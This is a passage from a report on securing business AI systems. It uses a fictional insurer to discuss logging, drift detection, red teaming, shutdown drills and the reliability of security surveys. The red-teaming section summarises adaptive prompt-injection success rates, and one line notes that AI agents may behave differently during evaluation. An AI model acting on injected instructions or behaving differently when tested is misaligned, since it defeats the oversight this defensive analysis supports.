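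Full logs also contain details of customers' accidents, injuries and addresses, so they need their own access controls and a deletion date. Wexcombe has to balance deleting the logs early against keeping them long enough to catch slow attacks.

To test the logging, an inspector could pick a conversation from three months ago and ask Wexcombe to reconstruct why the chatbot gave each answer. The inspector should also ask for an example of a suspicious event that staff found in the logs, when they found it and what they did about it. In a poll of more than 3,400 professionals by ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate and explain a serious AI incident, while 27% had little or no confidence. A reconstruction exercise would test whether the highly confident respondents are right.

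### Detecting drift

Drift detection compares a system's current behaviour with a record of its normal behaviour. Suppose Wexcombe's fraud model normally refers 6% of 1,000 weekly claims to an investigator. Chance alone makes that share vary from week to week, with a standard deviation of

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) ≈ 0.75 percentage points.

An alert set at three standard deviations will go off when the share rises above about 8.25% or falls below about 3.75%. Chance alone would trigger it roughly once in 370 weeks, but a firm that monitors 50 independent figures this way should expect a false alarm about every seven weeks. The alert would usually miss a rise from 6% to 7% in any single week, although that rise would stand out in a ten-week average.

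The baseline matters as much as the alert level. If the software recalculates "normal" every month from recent data, it will come to count the dishonest garage's slowly rising invoices as normal. Wexcombe should also compare each month's claims with those from a fixed period that somebody has checked.

Wexcombe could send the chatbot the same 200 questions every night and compare the answers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend repeated tests like this for commercial models. The comparison could reveal a change of model before the vendor's notice arrives.

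A dashboard shows only that somebody installed a monitoring tool. To check that the tool works, an inspector can ask for the date of the baseline, the alert levels, the name of the person who receives alerts and a record of how that person handled the last one. The inspector can also feed an altered batch of claims to a copy of the system and see whether anyone gets an alert.

### Red teaming

Red teaming means having specialists attack a system with the owner's permission. Its value depends heavily on whether they can change their approach when an attack fails. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, injections copied unchanged from the benchmark succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. When attackers had up to 64 attempts and could revise the injection after each failure, they succeeded on 31% to 95%. A firm that had only replayed the known attacks would have badly underestimated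 its risk.

Repeated attempts alone would account for some of this increase. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 64 has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^64). A business that reports that 99% of attacks failed therefore needs to say how many attempts the testers made for each goal.

It also needs to include what the successful attacks achieved. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the revised attacks reached 41% of the goals that involved only the model's answer, but 8% of those that required changing the connected systems. For Wexcombe, an altered bank account number is much more serious than a strange answer about windscreen cover.

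Testers should attack the system in the form customers use, with its real documents, permissions and filters. They learn little about Wexcombe's database by testing the language model alone. ASD's ACSC also warns that AI agents may behave differently during evaluation, so the test should resemble normal use. Because a new model or prompt can make earlier results invalid, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend continuous testing instead of a single exercise.

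Buyers may find it hard to judge the testers. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reported in August 2026 that CREST, a non-profit body for security testing companies, had launched a standard and accreditation for firms that test generative AI. Accreditation can show that a tester is competent, but not that the client gave the tester enough time or fixed what the tester found. A deployer that says its AI has been red teamed should have a dated report listing the version tested, the access the testers had, the number of attacks they tried and every attack that succeeded. It should also have a second test done after the repairs to check that they work.

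### Incident plans and switching the system off

In an ordinary incident plan, staff isolate a computer, install an update and restore a backup, but these steps may not fix an AI system. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that the repair might involve the prompt, a filter, the system's stored memories, the model version, its tool permissions or the data. They recommend separate instructions for handling prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool use and poisoning, and for returning to an earlier model.

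At Wexcombe, for example, the plan for handling a false page in the chatbot's collection should start with removing the page and clearing stored copies. Staff would then use the logs to find every customer who received an answer based on it. Someone must also have the authority to decide whether the insurer honours a promise the chatbot made. The best evidence that the plan works is a record of a rehearsal, including what went wrong and what the firm changed afterwards.

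Organisations sometimes have to stop an AI system before doing anything else. In interim advice from August 2026, quoted by Professional Security, the NCSC told organisations they should always be able to "pull the plug" on an AI agent immediately. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx said somebody must be able to do this without calling a meeting.

Many organisations don't seem to know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents didn't know, 32% thought their organisation could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. Some of the 56% may work in audit or privacy and not know what the operations team can do. But ISACA also found that only 12% had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. So at least 20% of respondents thought their organisation could halt a system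 within an hour even though it had no such process.

Stopping an AI system can take more than one step. Wexcombe can remove the chatbot from its website in seconds, but the vendor's servers may still be processing requests, and emails may be waiting to go out. Staff would also have to cancel the tokens for the customer database and the mail system.

The business should also decide in advance whether the payment system will hold new claims or pay them unchecked if the fraud model goes offline. ASD's ACSC recommends settings that make a system stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. To do this, Wexcombe needs enough investigators to check urgent claims by hand, or customers will wait weeks for repairs.

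A convincing shutdown drill would be held outside office hours, with only the staff normally on duty then. The record should include the time from the decision to shut the system down to its last action, because a chatbot's queued emails and payments can still go out after it has disappeared from the website. It should also show how long the staff managed without the system and whether they could restart it safely.

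## What firms report doing

Outsiders rarely see a firm's shutdown records or filter logs, so nearly every figure on how many businesses protect their AI systems comes from a survey. The results vary widely. In one survey, 4% of organisations had no controls for AI, and in another, 69% had no AI security practices. Much of the difference is probably due to whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question.

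### The UK's 2024 survey of AI users

DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), commissioned by the British government, is based on 350 interviews. IFF Research telephoned 10,924 businesses in January and February 2024 to obtain them. The survey covers nine sectors where AI use was likely to be high or where an attack could do wide damage, such as finance, health care and energy. It included only firms that already used AI (239 of those interviewed) or planned to (111). Interviewers asked for the person responsible for cyber security, who might be a head of IT or an office manager.

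Of the 239 firms using AI, 40% said they had "specific cyber security practices or processes in place explicitly regarding the ..." they deployed, 47% said they didn't and 13% didn't know. Among the 111 firms that planned to use AI but didn't yet, 50% expected to have such practices once their systems were running, 25% didn't and 25% were unsure.

The answers varied with the size of the firm and the way it had obtained its AI:

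| AI users | Share reporting AI-specific practices |
|---|---|
| All | 40% |
| Firms with 1–9 staff | 31% |
| Firms using only one AI technology | 35% |
| Firms that bought ready-made products | 31% |
| Firms that outsourced development | 63% |
| Firms that developed AI in-house | No clear difference from the average |

The 63% comes from only 35 firms, so its margin of error is about 16 percentage points, but the gap still looks too large to be due to chance. A firm that commissions a system has to write a contract, which gives someone an occasion to ask about security. Firm size probably also explains part of the gap, because the smallest firms were less likely than average to outsource language AI development (5% against 14%).

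More surprisingly, in-house developers were no more likely than average to report AI-specific practices, even though they have the most to protect. Some may have answered "no" because they rely on general access controls.

The question also asked for one answer per firm. Wexcombe could say yes on the strength of any one of its three systems.

### What the practices turned out to be

IFF's interviewers then asked 150 firms to summarise their practices. About 55 of these firms were describing plans for AI they hadn't yet deployed. The largest group, 29%, couldn't say what the practices were, and DSIT suggests that some of these respondents didn't work in IT. The most common practice named was "firewalls for AI" (27%), followed by making sure personal data wasn't shared with third parties (19%). Smaller groups named an external provider (9%), passwords (7%), usage policies (7%) or protection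 built into the software (6%), and a few mentioned insurance or staff training.

"Firewalls for AI" may have been a popular answer partly because of how the survey recorded replies. In the 20 pilot interviews, interviewers wrote down whatever they heard. IFF then turned the most common replies into three ready-made answers, including "Firewalls for AI", according to the technical report to DSIT's *AI cyber security survey* (2024). Interviewers didn't read the answers aloud, but one who heard "we've got a firewall" could easily have ticked "Firewalls for AI". Another ready-made answer, "AI-driven Attack Signal Intelligence", describes using AI to spot intruders rather than protecting an AI system.

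Few of the answers fit the definition of an AI-specific practice. A generous count, which includes AI firewalls, rules about sharing personal data and usage policies, comes to 53%, or less if some firms gave two of these answers. If that share also holds for firms already using AI, only about one in five of them (40% × 53% ≈ 21%) both reported practices and named an AI-specific one. None of the categories covers checks on training data, the security of model files or red teaming, though some of the people who couldn't name a practice may work for firms that do all three.

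### Why firms had none, and what they expected of suppliers

Of the firms that had no AI-specific practices and didn't intend to have any, 14% said they hadn't considered the matter or didn't know enough about it, and 14% said they didn't use AI for anything sensitive. Others said AI wasn't used widely enough to need special measures (11%) or that their general cyber security covered it (10%).

The last of these is the argument Wexcombe's IT manager might make, and it is a fair one for a chatbot with no access to other systems. A firm can be less sure of "nothing sensitive", because staff can paste sensitive information into a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, the most common product among AI users (38%). The firm would have to watch how its staff use the tool to know that the answer was true.

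IFF also asked all 350 firms whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products. 39% said no and 33% were unsure. Only 11% mentioned data protection and privacy, though 23% of large firms did. Among the smallest firms, 47% expected no particular features.

A manager could answer "no" here because they trust the vendor completely or because they have never thought about security. Only 3% said that security was already built in, so complete trust doesn't seem to have been the usual reason. Firms buying ready-made products were among the least likely to have their own security practices. Whatever the reason, this is a concern because these firms depend most on the vendor's security, yet only 17% of them mentioned data protection and privacy.

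Firms that reported AI-specific practices were also more likely to have ordinary security measures. Among them, 87% had a formal cyber security policy, compared with 72% of the whole sample, and 83% had a continuity plan that covered cyber incidents, compared with 67%. Their AI security looks more like an extension of an existing programme than a separate effort.

### The Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026

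DSIT warns against treating the 2024 results as representative of British business. The government's annual breaches survey is much better suited to describing British business as a whole. For that survey, the research company Ipsos interviewed a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone, and weighted the answers to match the country's employers by size, sector and region.

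That year's survey included questions on AI for the first time. DSIT reports that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Another 45% said AI wasn't relevant to them. Adoption was about twice as common in large firms (45%) as in businesses overall.

Interviewers asked the 31% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI whether they had specific practices or processes to manage its security risks. Of these, 24% said yes. The results list a further 38% as planning to introduce such practices within 12 months, and 31% had no plans to. Charities gave similar answers, with 27% saying yes.

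"Planning" overstates the middle group's answer, which the questionnaire in DSIT's technical report words as "No – but we may implement these in the next 12 months". A manager who has never discussed the matter could honestly choose that answer, because "may" requires only that the firm could act within a year. It is safer to add the 38% to the 31% and say that 69% of these businesses had no AI security practices when Ipsos called.

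Multiplying the 24% by the 31% gives about 7% of all UK businesses with employees. Far more have general controls that also protect AI accounts, with 73% of all businesses restricting administrator rights and 47% using two-factor authentication somewhere. Many of the 69% may therefore have some of the protection they need without thinking of it as AI security.

### Why 40% and 24% don't show a decline

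The two British results, 40% of firms in early 2024 and 24% in late 2025, don't show that AI security got worse, because the surveys differ in almost every way that could affect the results.

| | 2024 AI survey | 2025/2026 breaches survey |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses interviewed | 350, all using or planning to use AI | 2,112, whether or not they used AI |
| Sectors | Nine, chosen for AI use or importance | Nearly all private-sector industries |
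| Firms behind the percentage | AI users only | Firms using, adopting or considering AI |
| Practices asked about | Those "explicitly regarding" the AI deployed | Those that "manage the risks" of using AI |
| Answers other than "don't know" | Yes or no | Yes, no but may within a year, or no with no plans |
| Weighting | None | Size, sector and region |
| Share saying yes | 40% | 24% |

The third row matters a great deal. The 2025 percentage includes firms that were only considering AI, and a firm can hardly have practices for a system it doesn't possess. To put the 2024 result on a similar footing, take the 96 or so firms that said yes and divide by all 350 instead of the 239 users:

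96 / 350 ≈ 27%

Sampling alone gives a margin of error of nearly five points on the 27% and roughly four on the 24%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Size pulls in the same direction. Firms with fewer than ten staff made up 39% of the 2024 sample, but they are 81% of British employers, and they were less likely to report AI-specific practices. A rough correction is possible. If the AI users in the 2024 sample had the same mix of sizes as the sample as a whole, then a 31% rate among the smallest firms and 40% overall imply about 46% among the rest. With the national mix of sizes, the rate among AI users would have been

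0.81 × 31% + 0.19 × 46% ≈ 34%,

and spreading that over users and planners together brings it down to about 23%. This is almost exactly the later figure. The closeness is partly luck, since larger firms adopt AI more often and the true mix of AI users is therefore less dominated by tiny businesses. But the whole apparent decline can disappear without any firm having changed its behaviour.

The 2024 firms were also unusually security-minded. Among them, 33% had paid for or carried out penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the firm's systems, compared with 11% of businesses in the 2023 breaches survey. The figures for risk assessments were 59% and 29%. Weighting by size and sector would have removed some of this difference, but DSIT decided the sample was too small to weight.

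The effect of the wording is harder to estimate. In 2024, a firm with a half-written AI policy had to answer yes or no. In 2025, it could answer "may implement", and some firms that would have said yes in 2024 probably chose that answer, which would lower the 2025 figure. But the 2025 question asked about practices that "manage the risks" of AI, which could include more than the 2024 question's practices "explicitly regarding" AI, and that would raise the 2025 figure.

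The share of firms with AI security practices may have risen slightly, fallen slightly or stayed the same between the two surveys. To measure a trend, DSIT would have to ask a comparable sample the 2025 question again.

### Surveys by companies that sell security

Most other figures come from companies with something to sell. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) is a survey of security professionals by a firm that sells AI-based security software. Respondents saw a list of controls for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and marked the ones their organisation had:

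| Control | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on who can use AI tools | 60% |
| Data loss prevention (software that stops sensitive data leaving the firm) | 54% |
| Model monitoring or drift detection | 42% |
| Only self-hosted tools or models | 41% |
| Blocking public AI tools | 39% |
| Filtering of prompts, inputs or outputs | 34% |
| No controls | 4% |

This 4% and the British 69% are largely not comparable. Darktrace surveyed security professionals, and an organisation that employs one is unlike most British businesses. Darktrace's list of controls also included general measures such as data loss prevention, and a firm that had only blocked ChatGPT could mark one. DSIT asked respondents to decide for themselves whether they had specific practices for AI, and a long list of examples usually brings more measures to mind than a question without any.

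IBM's 2026 breach study put the use of access controls on AI models and data at 40%, while Darktrace found that 60% restricted which staff may open AI tools. The surveys covered similar organisations but asked about different controls, and restricting who can open a tool is much easier than restricting what a model and its data are exposed to.

Darktrace also reports that 37% of organisations had a formal policy on the safe use of AI, down from 45% in 2025. As with the British figures, the difference may come from a change in who responded. Organisations don't often drop policies, so that is a likelier explanation than a real eight-point fall.

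The report also seems to mislabel some figures. It gives the share of respondents "extremely or very" concerned about outside AI tools such as ChatGPT as 44% overall, but as 71% to 87% in five separate sectors. Adding the 32% who were "moderately" concerned brings the overall share to 76%, which fits the sector figures much better, so those figures probably include moderately concerned respondents too. The mistake doesn't affect the table of controls, but anyone quoting the public sector's 87% as "extremely or very" concerned would greatly overstate how worried people are.

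The consultancy PwC asked about preparedness instead of controls. It surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders from 71 countries in the spring and summer of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders’ AI threat list* (2026). Half of the executives responsible for security or technology put attacks on AI systems among their five biggest gaps in preparedness, more than for any other threat. The average company had introduced only three of seven data protection measures throughout the organisation, and only about half had classified their data by sensitivity. PwC sells advice on closing such gaps, but executives have little reason to exaggerate their own unreadiness, and the result is more consistent with DSIT's 69% than with Darktrace's 4%.

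### What practitioners have said since 2020

Researchers were asking the people who build and defend AI systems about security well before governments and vendors took an interest. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security officer at each of 28 organisations, and found that people at 25 of them lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Interviewing both was sensible. At Wexcombe, for example, the data scientists know where the training file came from and the IT manager knows who can log in to the server, but neither could answer properly for the other.

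*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) summarises interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% hadn't heard of any of the attacks listed, including poisoning, evasion and model inversion. Those practitioners can't meaningfully say whether their firm defends against poisoning. The paper also notes that practitioners often fail to separate machine learning security from general IT security, and so can overrate the measures they already have.

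Grosse and colleagues published a survey of 139 practitioners in 2022, before their larger study of access to training data. The 2022 survey is one of the few to have asked about actual attacks on AI systems as well as defences.

The newest academic work can't show how far practitioners' knowledge has improved since then. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) includes a survey of people working at different companies, but reports that the group was too small to generalise from.

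Zeltser's *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* describes a larger but less formal survey of more than 300 security professionals in 2026. Asked how they secured AI, they most often named the general-purpose tools and processes they already had, followed by features built in by AI and cloud providers, controls developed in-house and, last, specialised AI security products. The lack of tools that Kumar and colleagues found in 2020 is no longer the main obstacle, since plenty of specialised products now exist and most firms start with other measures.

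Starting with existing tools is reasonable, but it seems to leave gaps around agents. Organisations were least likely to have dedicated controls for the software that connects a model to its tools, the agent's own credentials, and the prompts, documents and memories it works from. Respondents most often named the credentials and the prompts, documents and memories as their greatest worries. Zeltser also found that the head of security was mainly accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations, and that one in eight hadn't yet decided who was. Firms where nobody is responsible for AI security will find it hard to answer survey questions about it well.

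### Have a quarter of firms been poisoned?

The surveys disagree most about how often attackers tamper with AI data. In 2025, IO, a company that sells compliance software under the name ISMS.online, announced that about a quarter of organisations had suffered data poisoning. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, two of the 139 practitioners (1.4%) reported a case.

*The state of information security report 2025* (2025), from ISMS.online (IO), draws on a Censuswide poll of 3,001 people who work in information security, 2,000 in the UK and the rest in the US. IO says they were managers or above and were polled in July and August 2025. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* gives the exact figure for poisoning as 26%.

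Many more firms began using AI in the three years between the two surveys. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI is breaking corporate security from within* reports that almost eight in ten of IO's respondents worked for organisations that had adopted AI or machine learning in the past year. A rise in poisoning is therefore plausible. The two surveys also had different kinds of respondents. A security manager reports on a whole organisation, which may run dozens of systems, while a practitioner may know only about one team's models.

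Neither explanation seems big enough for an eighteenfold difference. How respondents understood "poisoning" may account for more of it. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* defines it as interference with the data a model is trained on, and many firms don't train models. In DSIT's 2024 survey, only 21% of the firms using machine learning had developed it in-house. A manager at a firm that rents all its AI might still report poisoning after finding a false page in a chatbot's document collection, a batch of badly labelled data or a failed attempt. Only some of these would count as poisoning, even under a broad definition.

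Poisoning is also very hard to notice, as the poor results of filters and trigger searches suggest. If the 26% figure is accurate and firms detect only half of successful attacks, about half of all organisations would have been poisoned. Many security staff can't identify even attacks that are much more visible. In ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit*, a third of the 681 professionals polled in February 2026 couldn't say whether their organisation had suffered an attack that used AI. Such attacks include AI-written phishing emails, which arrive where people are looking.

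IO's figure for malware is believable. In its survey, 29% of respondents said malware had affected their organisation, and in the 2025/2026 breaches survey 23% of large British businesses reported that malware had targeted their devices. But IO's respondents reported poisoning nearly as often as malware, which is one of the most ordinary attacks. Only 3% of the large businesses in the breaches survey reported that outsiders had gained unauthorised access to their files or networks. An attacker can poison data without breaking in, as Wexcombe's dishonest garage did, so that low figure doesn't settle whether IO's poisoning figure is right.

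The figure for fines is much harder to accept. Security Boulevard reports that only 29% of IO's respondents said they had not been fined over a data breach or a violation of data protection rules in the past 12 months, which would mean that around 70% had been. The UK's data protection regulator has usually fined no more than a few dozen organisations a year, and even with American penalties and other regulators included, some 2,000 fined respondents are very hard to explain. Many of them must have misread the question, guessed or clicked through the list, and they may have done the same with poisoning.

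The closest British figure comes from research IFF did for DSIT, which asked firms that outsourced their AI development whether the resulting service had led to a breach. Four percent said yes, which is one firm in a group of at most 35, and another 11% had found a vulnerability without being breached. The question covered breaches of every kind, so that one firm may not have experienced poisoning.

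The two cases in 139 are probably an undercount, because practitioners can't report poisoning they haven't detected. Even if the sample were random, it would be small enough to be compatible with a true rate of reported cases from about 0.2% to 5%. IO's 26% is far above that range and comes from a poll with at least one other result that can't be right. Until someone asks firms which data the attacker changed and how they found out, the lower figure is the better guide to how many have knowingly dealt with poisoning. No one knows how many firms have had poisoning they didn't detect.

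## Why a survey answer can differ from practice

In DSIT's 2024 survey, 40% of AI users reported AI-specific practices. DSIT published the full questionnaire and a count of every call, so this figure can be examined more closely than most like it. It could be wrong because of chance, because the firms that took part differed from those that didn't, or because some firms' answers didn't match what they did. A survey's usual margin of error covers only chance.

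### Chance

Suppose IFF Research had picked its 239 AI users at random from all the firms in Britain that use AI. A different random 239 would have given a slightly different percentage. The usual 95% margin for a share p among n respondents is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 239) ≈ 6 percentage points,

so the result would be 34% to 46%. Halving the margin would take four times as many interviews.

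The sample wasn't random, so the real margin of error is wider. It had too many medium and large firms, and weighting corrects for this by counting some answers more than others, so the result depends on fewer firms. In the 2025/2026 breaches survey, DSIT treats 2,112 weighted business interviews as equivalent to 1,376 from a simple random sample. The reduction would have been proportionally larger in the AI survey. If its AI users had the same mix of sizes as the whole sample, weighting by size alone would have made the 239 interviews equivalent to about 137, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

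Readers can easily miss even this kind of error. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics regulator, reviewed the breaches survey for the first time in March 2026. *Statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) calls the statistics clear and insightful but finds that DSIT presents their uncertainty in an overly complex way. The regulator recommended that DSIT state margins of error plainly, show the total population of each group beside them and look for ways to streamline its long bulletin. It planned to discuss progress with DSIT by December 2026. DSIT replied that the review had ended only a month before the 2025/2026 results came out, so most changes would have to wait for the next edition.

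Population totals will help readers judge the results for universities, where 49 out of 175 took part. They give little indication of whether the 2,112 businesses that took part resemble the other 1.4 million. None of the recommendations deals with whether the answers are true, and a reader who sees "24%, plus or minus 4" may well assume that the margin accounts for every source of error.

### Which firms took part

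IFF's calls to 10,924 firms ended as follows:

| Result of the calls | Firms |
|---|---|
| No direct contact with the respondent | 5,056 |
| Contact, but no definite outcome | 2,707 |
| No AI and no plans for it | 1,059 |
| Number out of service or wrong | 968 |
| Refused | 486 |
| Interviewed | 350 |
| Unavailable during the survey | 234 |
| Turned away because a quota was full | 64 |

The calling procedure probably favoured firms that take security seriously. Interviewers asked for the person responsible for cyber security, and the script told them to end the call if nobody at the site could answer questions, so firms where nobody is responsible for security would tend to drop out. Interviewers also explained the subject before asking whether it was a good time to talk, which gave managers with nothing to report a reason to say they were busy.

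The firms that stayed on the line do look unusually careful. Some of the gap in risk assessments (59%, against 29% in the official survey that DSIT cites) is due to size, because large firms do more of everything. Comparing firms of the same size removes that explanation:

| | AI survey, early 2024 | Breaches survey, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 staff, formal cyber security policy | 60% | 31% |
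| 1–9 staff, continuity plan covering cyber security | 51% | 29% |
| 250 or more staff, formal cyber security policy | 88% | 89% |
| 250 or more staff, continuity plan covering cyber security | 93% | 85% |

The large firms in the two surveys are much alike, but the smallest firms in the AI survey were nearly twice as likely to have these documents as those in the breaches survey. Small firms that use AI may be better organised than other small firms, in which case the AI survey describes them correctly. Or well-organised small firms may be more willing to discuss security with a stranger, in which case the 40% is too high. The difference in sectors could also explain some of the gap. DSIT deposits anonymised data from the breaches survey in the UK Data Archive, so a researcher could check the small AI users there to see which of the first two explanations fits better.

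### The worst case for firms that did not answer

Non-response bias is error that arises because those who answer a survey differ from those who don't. It is possible to work out how large it could be without assuming anything about the missing firms. If a share r of eligible firms answers and p of them say yes, while q of the silent firms would have said yes, the share for all firms is

r × p + (1 − r) × q.

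Nobody knows q, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so the true share lies between r × p and r × p + (1 − r).

The value of r depends on which calls count. If they are the calls to firms that IFF interviewed, that refused or that were unavailable, r is about one third (350 of 1,070). With p at 40%, the lower bound is then 13% and the upper bound is 80%.

One third is a high estimate of the share of eligible firms that took part, because it leaves out the thousands of firms that never gave a definite outcome. About a quarter of the firms whose AI plans IFF established were using AI or planning to. If that share also applies to all the firms that refused, were unavailable or never gave a definite outcome, about 14% of eligible firms took part, and the bounds widen to 6% and 91%.

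These bounds do not account for chance. They are calculated as if every answer were true, and "don't know" is counted as something other than yes. They also depend on the assumption that firms already using AI were as likely to take part in the survey as firms that only planned to use it.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the firms that didn't answer. Suppose one third of firms answered and 40% of those said yes. If the other firms were at least half as likely to say yes, but no more likely, the true share would lie between 27% and 40%. That assumption seems reasonable given how careful the participants were, but it is still a guess.

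Nonresponse could also bias the breaches survey. Its adjusted response rate for businesses was 13%, down from 27% in the last survey before the pandemic, so the true figure behind its 24% could be anywhere from about 3% to 90%, depending on how the firms that didn't respond would have answered. Ipsos called each firm at least seven times unless it got an interview, a refusal or a clear sign that the firm was ineligible. Weighting corrects for small firms answering less often than large ones, but not for careless small firms answering less often than careful ones.

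DSIT points out that a response rate measures only the potential for bias, and that earlier research, mostly on consumer surveys, often found little connection between response rates and actual bias. A survey that 13% of firms answer can be accurate if those firms resemble the rest, and the bounds show how much its accuracy depends on that resemblance.

### What false answers do to a percentage

Even if every firm in the country answered, some answers would be wrong. Sensitivity and specificity measure how often firms answer correctly. Sensitivity is the share of firms with a practice that say they have it. Specificity here is the share of firms without the practice that give any answer except yes, including "don't know", which the survey allowed.

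If T is the true share of firms with the practice, the share that says yes is

reported share = sensitivity × T + (1 − specificity) × (1 − T).

Solving for T gives the correction:

T = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If sensitivity is 95% and specificity is 80%, the reported 40% corresponds to a true rate of (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.75, or about 27%. In a group of 1,000 firms, about 267 would have the practice, and 253 of them would say so. Of the 733 without it, 147 would also say yes, so more than a third of the 400 positive answers would be false. The share is this large because most firms lack the practice, and only those firms can give a false positive.

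Dividing by 0.75 also widens the margin of sampling error from 6 points to about 8, so the corrected share would run from roughly 18% to 35%.

The next table shows what the true share would be for other values, with 40% reported in every case.

| Specificity | Sensitivity 95% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| 80% | 27% | 33% | 50% |
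| 70% | 15% | 20% | 33% |

If specificity were 60%, the survey would report 40% even if no firm had any AI security practices at all.

To measure sensitivity and specificity, researchers would have to inspect a sample of firms and compare their findings with the firms' survey answers. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI security, so both values are unknown and nobody can say which cell of the table describes British firms.

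The values also depend on which of the four levels of a claim counts as having the practice. The same answers can have high specificity for written policies but low specificity for controls that work.

False answers can also distort comparisons between groups. Among firms that outsourced their AI development, 63% said they had security practices, compared with 31% of those that bought ready-made products. Some managers who outsourced may have assumed that the contractor dealt with security. Suppose 40% of the outsourcing firms without practices said yes for that reason, but only 10% of the ready-made buyers without practices said yes. If 95% of the firms with practices in each group said yes, the true shares would be about 42% and 25%, and the gap would shrink from 32 points to 17.

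### Respondents who do not know

Many wrong answers probably come from people who are trying to be accurate. In 2024, 13% of AI users answered "don't know" when asked about AI-specific practices. If all of them had such practices, the share would rise from 40% to 53%. Among AI users, 9% couldn't name the product their firm was using, and they are unlikely to know how the firm protects it.

People who guess are a bigger problem for a survey than people who admit they don't know. For the breaches survey, Ipsos asked each firm for the person with the most responsibility for cyber security, yet 22% of businesses couldn't say whether they had any cyber insurance. That should be one of the easier questions, because a firm either has a policy or doesn't. When Ipsos asked firms using, adopting or considering AI about practices to manage its risks, only about 7% gave no definite answer. The two groups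 of firms aren't the same, but it would be odd if managers knew more about their AI safeguards than about their insurance. Some of the definite answers about AI were probably guesses.

Survey answers are more likely to differ from practice because the people who give them often don't have an IT role. DSIT found that in firms with fewer than ten staff, only 3% of the people responsible for cyber security had a specific IT role. Most of the others ran the business or part of it. In firms with 10 to 49 staff, the most common respondent was an office manager.

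Larger firms have specialists, but one specialist rarely knows about every system, as at Wexcombe, so an honest answer may depend on which system the specialist thinks of.

Asking respondents for details exposes some doubtful answers. If the 29% of those claiming a practice who couldn't say what it was is typical of firms already using AI, only about 28% of AI users both claimed a practice and could name one (40% × 71%). Some of the other firms may have good security but a respondent who knows little about it, so 28% isn't a reliable estimate of the true share either.

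### What counts as a practice

The 2024 questionnaire, in DSIT's technical report, gives interviewers no definition of "practices or processes" to read out. Interviewers did read out a definition of cyber security, covering any strategy, process, practice or technology that protects networks, computers, programs or data, but they did so after the AI questions, at the start of the next set.

A manager who had told staff not to paste customer names into ChatGPT could reasonably call that a practice and answer yes. Another manager with the same rule might think the question's words "specific" and "explicitly" meant something more technical, and answer no. Both answers would be honest, but the survey would record the two firms differently.

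Respondents also had trouble with the term "AI". After the pilot, IFF added examples such as ChatGPT to its list of AI technologies to help firms recognise what they were using, but it gave no examples in the question about security practices. Even with the examples in the list, a notable number of respondents said they used none of the listed technologies but did use something else, which IFF later found belonged to one of the listed categories.

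Testing a questionnaire can reveal words that people don't understand. When Ipsos piloted the breaches survey, respondents struggled with "pseudonymisation" and some interviewers couldn't pronounce it, so Ipsos removed it. Problems with the word "practices" are harder to find this way, because respondents know the word and don't ask what it means.

### The wish to look good

Social desirability bias is the tendency of respondents to give answers that make them look good. It could easily affect a security survey, since few managers want to tell an interviewer that their firm does nothing to protect a system it relies on.

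In its technical report on the breaches survey, DSIT accepts that organisations may give answers that reflect favourably on them, and that those with serious incidents may be less willing to take part, so the survey may count too few incidents. It says it has "no direct evidence of this", for example from cognitive testing, and that it assures respondents of confidentiality. DSIT is discussing incidents, but the same tendency to give favourable answers would make a survey count too many protections.

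The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring. Ipsos did cognitive testing, in which researchers ask people how they understood a question, with eight organisations. Three were businesses, and all eight had taken part in the previous survey and agreed to further research. Such interviews can show that a question is confusing, but not whether a practice that a manager describes exists. Ipsos's other checks also compared answers with other answers. For instance, the team listened again to recordings with unusually high or low figures and changed the answers of two organisations.

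Studies of individuals have examined the bias more directly. *I never reuse passwords!* (Abels, Smith and Ortloff, 2025) presents 13 statements for detecting it in surveys about security and privacy. Each statement describes either good behaviour that is rare or bad behaviour that is common, so a person who claims a perfect record is probably embellishing. Scores correlated only moderately (0.43) with those on a standard test of the general wish to look good, so someone who is candid about other subjects may still exaggerate about security.

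IT staff may feel more of this pressure than most people. In a small early trial by Abels and colleagues, people with a background in computing rated the good behaviours as slightly more desirable than others did (a median of 6 versus 5 on a seven-point scale). The finished scale is validated only for people without that background, so it can't yet be used to measure the bias among the managers who answer business surveys.

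Promising confidentiality probably helps only partly. Abels and colleagues cite research in which people admitted more to a computer than to an interviewer, but also meta-analyses in which the survey method made very little difference. Some bias remained even in anonymous online surveys. In 96% of Ipsos's business interviews, respondents spoke to an interviewer by telephone.

### Comparing answers with what people did

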